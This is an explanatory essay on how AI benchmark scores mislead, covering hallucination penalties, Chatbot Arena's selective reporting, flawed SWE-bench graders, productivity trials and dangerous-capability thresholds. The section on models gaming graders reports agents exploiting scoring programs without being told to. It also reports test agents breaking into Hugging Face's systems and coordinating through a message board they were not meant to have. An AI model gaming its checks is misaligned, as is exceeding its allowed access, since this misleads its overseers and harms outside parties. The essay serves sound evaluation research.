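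This flaw could have affected a headline ranking. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4 of the company's index weighted accuracy and hallucination rate equally, at 6.25% each. If the index simply reversed the hallucination rate so that lower was better, the model in the example would have scored slightly lower after learning ten new facts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the version 5 weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for the absence of hallucination. Under those weights, the model's score would rise.

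At least one widely quoted index now penalises false statements, though the 2025 survey of leaderboards was too early to include it. Such penalties are also spreading to other kinds of test. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark for legal work now gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

### How much hallucination do leaderboards cause?

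Kalai and colleagues prove that accuracy rewards guessing, and their experiment shows that it can make a useful safeguard appear to worsen a model. Neither result measures how many of today's hallucinations exist because developers used accuracy to guide their decisions. The proof describes the best strategy for maximising a test score, and the experiment didn't examine how developers choose between methods.

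Some evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model had lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept a lower score in return for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination has decreased substantially since the early models. That decrease happened while most of the main benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when the preprint appeared, and a company that trains its own models can penalise errors internally without waiting for public leaderboards to change.

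The negative scores at high penalties suggest that overconfidence also causes bluffing. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will guess when it should abstain, even if its incentives are right. Years of training towards accuracy might have produced that overconfidence, but the experiment can't rule out other causes. A direct test would be to train several copies of one pretrained model in the same way, select some by accuracy and others by a score that penalises wrong answers, and count the false statements each group makes to ordinary users.

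Researchers also disagree about where penalties belong. Kalai and colleagues would add them to existing benchmarks in general, and they criticise SWE-bench for scoring a wrong repair the same as an admission of doubt. When Artificial Analysis launched its own test, it limited the complaint to facts, arguing that models should never make them up but that a programming attempt that might fail can still be useful. That seems right when software tests will catch the failure, but not when a faulty change would reach customers unnoticed. An open rubric could state a different penalty for each case.

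One weakness of open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that real users hardly ever state a penalty. A model could learn to hold back when a question mentions one and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Tests with an unstated penalty are closer to normal use, and could also check whether a model recognises by itself that a medical question calls for more caution than one about film trivia. But someone then has to decide how bad each error is. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check", which is often the most useful reply.

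## How do selective reporting, faulty graders and cheating inflate scores?

A well-chosen metric can still give a misleading score if a developer publishes only its best result, the grader rejects good work or accepts bad work, or the model passes without doing the task. The best-studied case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes.

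### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. Anyone can type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model i a strength θ_i and assumes that

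chance that i beats j = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to points:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

If model A beats model B three times out of four, its strength is three times B's and its lead is 191 points. If B beats C two times out of three, B leads C by 120 points. The formula then puts A 311 points ahead of C and predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A model with a 17-point lead would win only about 52% of the time.

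Predictions like this need a chain of comparisons linking all the models, and voters' requests have to stay broadly similar over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) doubted that the Arena met these conditions. They found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes by spring 2025, although the Arena listed only 47 as retired. The share of requests in languages other than English had also grown from 24% to 44% in under two years. A model that is good at Russian but was withdrawn early therefore keeps a rating based mostly on English requests. In their simulation of four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

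### Picking the best of many private tests

The Arena also let companies test unreleased models under code names, without publishing the scores of versions they dropped. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 10 private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They traced none to a university. Models can be wrong about their own origin, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

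Reporting only the highest of several scores inflates the result, just as the best of 1,000 random guessers looks better than chance. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from choosing the best of ten versions. But the simulation draws the ratings from a bell curve, so the gain depends on the standard deviation the team chose. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the 50-point gain from 20 versions given in an appendix to the same paper requires only about 27.

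In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators, LMArena, disputed the figure. They called the assumed spread arbitrary and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses chance errors in the ratings with real differences between versions. The operators simulated identical versions, so their 11 points are due to chance alone.

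The formulas in *The Leaderboard Illusion* can be used to separate the two effects. With 3,000 votes per version, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The table shows the average gain from publishing the best of 27 versions, under three assumptions about how much the versions really differ.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Total gain | Due to a better version | Due to luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
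| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the more a company gains by choosing the one that scores highest, and the smaller the share of that gain due to luck. This supports LMArena's argument that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best version. Customers who get that version benefit, at least if they share the voters' tastes. But the ranking still compares companies unfairly. If two companies produce equally good versions and only one can test 27 of them on the Arena's voters, that company will probably rank higher.

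In live experiments on the Arena, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference was well within chance, since the margins of error were about 27 and 20 points. But a company that can publish the higher of two chance results still gains on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the margins were similar, this gap is only just larger than chance would explain.

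Private tests also give a developer real requests to train on, and some of these recur. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on training data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it, which suggests that the improvement was specific to Arena-style requests. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard replies, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

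### Llama 4 and the Arena's new rules

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena. This put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the score came from a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one Meta had released. The launch text, reproduced in Willison (2025), did mention an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss it.

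The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they added the released version to the ranking. It ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also warns that the gaps between models were often marginal. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's account of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

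LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer could test several versions, that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Willison complained that LMArena didn't address the main issue in its first replies, which was that companies could hide the scores of all the versions they dropped.

Some of the rules have since changed. By September 2025, LMArena was marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model received enough new votes after release. It had also promised a public list of retired models. The organisation, now called Arena, addressed swaps like Meta's more directly in its April 2026 policy. Developers that show a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the version shown is identical to the one released. But they may still test several versions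 privately, receive the results in confidence and withdraw a version during testing, so readers of the ranking can't tell how many attempts preceded a score.

### When the grader is wrong

SWE-bench uses software tests to decide whether a model has fixed a reported problem. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed tasks they considered broken or unclear. In February 2026, OpenAI said that this version no longer measured the ability of the strongest models.

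OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests, a figure that *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) also reports. This means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because problems that models often fail are more likely to be faulty.

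*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes two kinds of faulty test that OpenAI found. Narrow tests require a detail that the task description never specified, such as the name of a helper function in the original solution. Wide tests check for behaviour that the description never mentioned. Either kind could reject code that does everything the description asks for.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that works from the task alone, but they can give an advantage to one that saw the original solution in training. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks have such faults, and two models can each solve 80% of the sound ones. If the first model fails every faulty task, it scores 56%. If the second has memorised the details needed to pass half of the faulty tasks, it scores 71%, although it is no better at programming. OpenAI's audit also found signs that leading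 models had seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July 2026 it estimated, after an audit, that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. In the audit, five software engineers reviewed each task that an earlier check had flagged. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

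The second score is higher than the 70% of tasks that were sound, so at least 10 points of it must come from broken tasks. A model might have passed those by memorising or guessing details, or because some tests were too lenient. How much of the rise remains once the broken tasks are excluded depends on how many of them each model passed, but we can calculate limits on it.

| Recorded score | Lowest possible score on sound tasks | Highest possible score on sound tasks |
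| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.3% | 0% | 33% |
| 80.3% | 72% | 100% |

Even in the least favourable case, the score on sound tasks rose from 33% to 72%, so broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Memorisation could explain more of it, since a model may also have seen the solutions to sound tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about evidence of memorisation to its own SWE-bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5. Anthropic's screening also flagged some SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation.

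### When the model games the grader

A model can also pass a sound task without solving it if it can interfere with the grading. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, showed that an agent built for the purpose could exploit weaknesses in eight prominent agent benchmarks. According to Buntz's account, the agent scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. The team blames poor isolation, meaning that the agent under test can reach the parts of the system that score it.

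The experiment proves that high scores are possible without ability, but not that the models on public leaderboards got their scores this way. Buntz also describes work from 2025 in which METR caught OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting graders without being told to cheat. On certain research tasks where the model could see the scoring program, this happened in as many as 100% of attempts.

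Cheating can reverse a ranking, and you can't tell from the scores alone that it has. A model that solves 60% of tasks and never cheats ranks below one that honestly solves 45% and successfully cheats on 40% of the rest, because the second model scores 67%.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they weren't supposed to have. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

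Keeping the answers secret is not enough protection, because an agent that knows the scorer's rules can satisfy them without meeting the goal behind them. Hiding the scorer removes one opportunity to cheat, but this case suggests that some agents will search for the scorer. METR's conclusion about motive is tentative because it is inferred from what the agents wrote and did.

### Publishing every submission

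Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every version a company tests, and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time. The main reason for publication is that readers who know a company tested 27 versions can estimate how much luck may have contributed to its best score, which they couldn't do from that score alone. Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep a model anonymous before launch, but the Arena could release the results afterwards.

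The Arena's remedy of collecting new votes also reduces the effect of luck. In the example of 27 identical versions, the winner's 13 extra points would disappear if only new votes counted. If the rating combined the original 3,000 votes with 2,000 new ones, about 8 of those points would remain. New votes don't show how many versions a company tried or remove the advantage of choosing from more versions. Nobody has yet compared leaderboards with and without full disclosure to see whether companies behave differently.

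A shared leaderboard can't enforce disclosure for tests that a company runs itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, for example, reports a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI didn't disclose what the test contains or how it was checked. Outsiders also can't know how many other internal tests showed a smaller improvement.

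### Auditing graders

The SWE-bench audits are strong evidence that checking graders finds faults that ordinary use misses. These faults can have a large effect on scores. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, more than doubled after fixes to the grader and a change of harness. But SWE-bench Verified had passed a human review before its release, so a single check is not enough.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail with the results of manual reviews, any requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, outsiders could recalculate old scores on the sound tasks and replace the wide limits in the table above with actual figures. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a partial example of such a trail. In an October 2026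 entry, Arena explained a change in how it scores agents' use of the command line, warned that many models' positions had shifted and promised to publish recalculated scores.

Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to audit. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warn that some companies sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. Bansal and Maini simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and they trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two copies' replies to 805 new requests.

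GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy only 39% of the time. In Arena-style ratings, this put the copy 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as the evaluator and 81 points behind with Claude. The size of the effect is uncertain because language models may favour familiar answers more or less strongly than human experts do. But the experiment shows that an evaluator can favour its customers without leaking a question or intending to help them.

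The Berkeley study supports a broader audit that covers the whole harness. The designers of an agent benchmark could run an agent that tries to score without doing the tasks, and fix whatever it exploits before publishing. This would catch known weaknesses, though a more capable model might find others.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test, so a reviewer can tell a solution from an exploit when both receive full marks. The best evidence for reviewing transcripts is that a result can change substantially once evaluators identify cheating, as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Reviewers still have to decide what counts as cheating, and they may reasonably disagree when a task's rules are vague.

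The main practical obstacle to finding cheating is the volume of records. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than a few people can read closely. Evaluators will probably need language models to search such records, and should then check a sample by hand to estimate how much cheating the search misses.

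## Does a high score predict useful work?

Even an honest score from a sound grader can be a poor predictor of useful work. For example, a model might pass the tests on old problem reports but write code that no project would accept. Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is how well a score reflects the ability it stands for. Researchers can test it by checking whether the items cover the important parts of the ability, whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities, and whether scores predict results outside the test.

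*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test. A score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions. Suppose a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks are a fair sample and the model hasn't seen them before, it should pass about 60% of similar tasks with similar tests. To conclude that it can resolve 60% of real problems in open-source software, we must also assume that the projects' maintainers would accept any code that passes, and that the benchmark's 12 repositories resemble other open-source projects. The paper recommends stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence on each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

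### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as "language understanding". They compare benchmarks presented this way to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold arbitrary categories, including one just for carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A benchmark likewise contains only the data that particular people collected, yet researchers have treated record scores on ImageNet and GLUE as progress towards general vision or language ability.

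Raji and colleagues also object that designers often choose tasks based on what data is available, rather than on a theory of the ability being tested. They cite Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that years of competition to classify irises and mushrooms had no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The early speech recognition contests had less of this problem because people wanted speech transcribed.

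A finite test can be valid, because a random sample of items can represent a much larger pool. But nobody can list the situations that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. A narrower claim, such as that a model can fix reported problems in 12 named Python projects, at least has a pool to sample from.

### What benchmark papers justify

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the creators of language model benchmarks deal with such questions. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

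| What the article did | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the ability or quality it measured | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

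The first two figures give too favourable a picture. Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. A mere suggestion that the design captured what users wanted could count as evidence of validity. Exact match was the only metric in 40.7% of the articles. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors explain how their tasks and metrics follow from the definition.

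Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and material borrowed from other tests can miss part of the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. The AIME mathematics contest, for example, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model calculates with large numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same article in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where chance would give 0). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted ones.

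### Do tests of the same ability agree?

If one general ability drives performance on most tasks, even a haphazard selection of tasks could rank models correctly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, and compared how each one ranked the models. Their main analysis excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

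Benchmarks of the same ability mostly agreed, while benchmarks of the same safety quality often did not. But benchmarks of different abilities agreed about as well as benchmarks of the same one, except for summarisation. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual answers by comparing two ways of predicting held-back answers for each pair of benchmarks. One gave each model a single ability level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. By this measure, a knowledge test and a reasoning test were no more distinct than two reasoning tests. Separate levels raised AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

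This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in a language model. The models with known sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their result supports using a reasoning score to pick out stronger models, but not the claim that a higher score shows better reasoning in particular.

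Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a language model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Part of a model's score therefore reflects how well it handles the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

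Agreement between benchmarks can't show that any of them predicts useful work, since they may all omit the same things. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested usefulness directly. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Because the developers defined the 246 tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

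The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help.

The trial isolates the effect of access to early-2025 AI tools on experts working in large projects they know well, a setting where it is hard for AI to help. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

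METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex (METR, 2026). Negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Tools | Change in task time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

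*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. In METR's figures, it changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, although the new interval includes zero.

METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. If AI halved the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and didn't affect the other 60, the true saving would be 20%. But if developers withheld half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure only 12.5%. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

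Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

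### Would the people who run a project accept the code?

Code that works can still need repairs, which is part of the reason benchmark success doesn't save more time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in the trial. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do the task from scratch.

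METR (2026) repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified with maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50% of the human level.

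Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below benchmark scores, and about half of the passing patches would not have been accepted. Some of these broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written. Approval rates also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level and depended on which models METR included.

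Maintainers and software tests judged the same patches, so the study isolates the effect of the grader's standard. It may be biased against the models, however, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, with a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. But OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have met the maintainers' standards with better instructions or feedback.

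### More code, but how much more software?

Studies of ordinary work often count output instead of timing fixed tasks. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that 802 developers produced pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Pull requests vary in size, so this figure measures the volume of activity more directly than its value.

Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output there. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree. It is doubtful that the code is as concise as before. In METR's first trial, developers using AI produced 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work,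 even though they took longer to finish their tasks.

Epoch AI analysed the public code for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. This measure should be less sensitive to padding than a count of lines, but it relies on the models' judgment and doesn't show whether users benefited from the changes.

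Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, followed the work further towards its users. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A gap this large can arise even if AI really does make people code faster. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

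1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release (s = 0.36) and becomes 2.8 times faster (k = 2.8), a team can make 30% more releases in the same time. Even instant coding would raise the gain only to about 56%, because someone still has to decide what to build, review it and release it.

Other records suggest that code review has become more of a burden. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. The data are a vendor's observations, not a randomised comparison, so other changes in the teams may have contributed.

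### Can research agents produce research?

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested a more complete piece of work by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. The study separates whether agents can build and run experiments from whether they can produce findings that experts accept, and it used much newer models than METR's studies of code. But two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer.

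Existing benchmarks mostly test steps that come before a real scientific contribution. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between code that runs, correct results and a real scientific contribution, and leave the last for future evaluations to test. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, one Claude configuration wrote programs that ran 92.2% of the time but completed only 32.4% of the tasks. A metric that checked only whether the code ran would have greatly overstated its performance.

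Expert impressions of an idea may not predict its results either. On MLRC-Bench, agents propose a new machine learning method and then build it. Ratings of the methods' novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods worked. The ratings may still have been accurate, since a novel method can easily fail.

### Poor metrics, slow adoption or the surrounding work?

The evidence that metrics are partly to blame is strongest for SWE-bench Verified. When a maintainer rejects a patch that passes the tests, the tests have left out qualities the maintainer cares about. Slow adoption and review queues can't explain such a rejection.

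Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the developers in METR's trials. In the first trial, they used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. By the second trial, many didn't want to work without AI. Adoption may matter more in companies that have barely changed how they work, but these trials didn't cover those companies.

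Limits in the surrounding work better explain the gap between coding activity and releases, although low-quality code could also cause it by taking longer to review. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some teams AI tools, some extra reviewers and some both. If releases rose sharply only in the teams with both, review would be the main limit.

### When scores still forecast usefulness

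A benchmark score can predict the rate of useful work even when the two numbers differ. If maintainers accept about half of the patches that pass, a buyer can halve the score to get a rough forecast. METR's data support this for large differences between models. Maintainers accepted far more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, as the models' test results would suggest. Low scores are also informative, since METR's small check found that maintainers rarely wanted a patch that had failed the tests.

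Scores can also predict performance on real projects if success only means that the code works. METR's time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implied that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. On the real tasks in METR's 2025 review, which took people 1.3 hours on average, it passed the tests 38% of the time. That is roughly what the time horizon predicts, given the margin of error of 19 points either way.

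Small differences in score are a much poorer guide to useful work. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches in the maintainer study and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. GPT-5 had 61, but its code was substantially worse than Opus 4's. The relationship could also weaken if developers train models to pass automatic tests without rewarding the qualities that maintainers look for. Anyone who uses past approval rates to interpret new scores would need to repeat the review with new models, and METR's comparison stops at models from late 2025.

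## What can a metric show about dangerous capabilities?

A company that overrates a programming model finds out within weeks and loses some working time, but a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon needs to be detected before anyone uses it. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards, and test new models to judge whether they have reached one. Because the tests have to be safer than the danger itself, testers ask a model about viruses or let it attack an imitation company network. Someone then has to decide what the results mean for actual viruses and companies.

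### From a measurement to a decision

Developers and lawmakers rely on measurement and judgement to different degrees.

| Threshold | What someone measures | What someone has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity | Scores on hacking exercises | Whether the model could attack well-defended real systems |
| Anthropic's CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Experts' ratings of plans written with the model's help | Whether the model could replace scarce experts |
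| Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration in AI research | Growth in the scores of its models | How much of the growth AI caused, and whether it will last |
| The EU's criterion for systemic risk | Computation spent on training | Whether that much computation implies dangerous ability |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat, and High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model, and promises them during development too if the model is Critical.

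None of these definitions contains a test score, so OpenAI's staff have to judge how a model's results relate to each level. Part of their evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and in September it placed the model at that level.

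"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of evidence than "has shown", but it can still be the right one. If safeguards cause a loss c, and going without them when they are needed causes a loss H, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds c/H. If H is 100 times c, the threshold is 1%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, so part of the loss c falls on legitimate researchers.

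Metrics also influence which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A serious danger that nobody knows how to measure could therefore go untracked.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on the computation used in training rather than on tests of a model's abilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size trained on 20 trillion tokens is just above it,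 at 1.2 × 10^25, although the two might do equally well on every test of dangerous knowledge.

But developers can calculate the number before training starts, and poor testing can't lower it. Under the law, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

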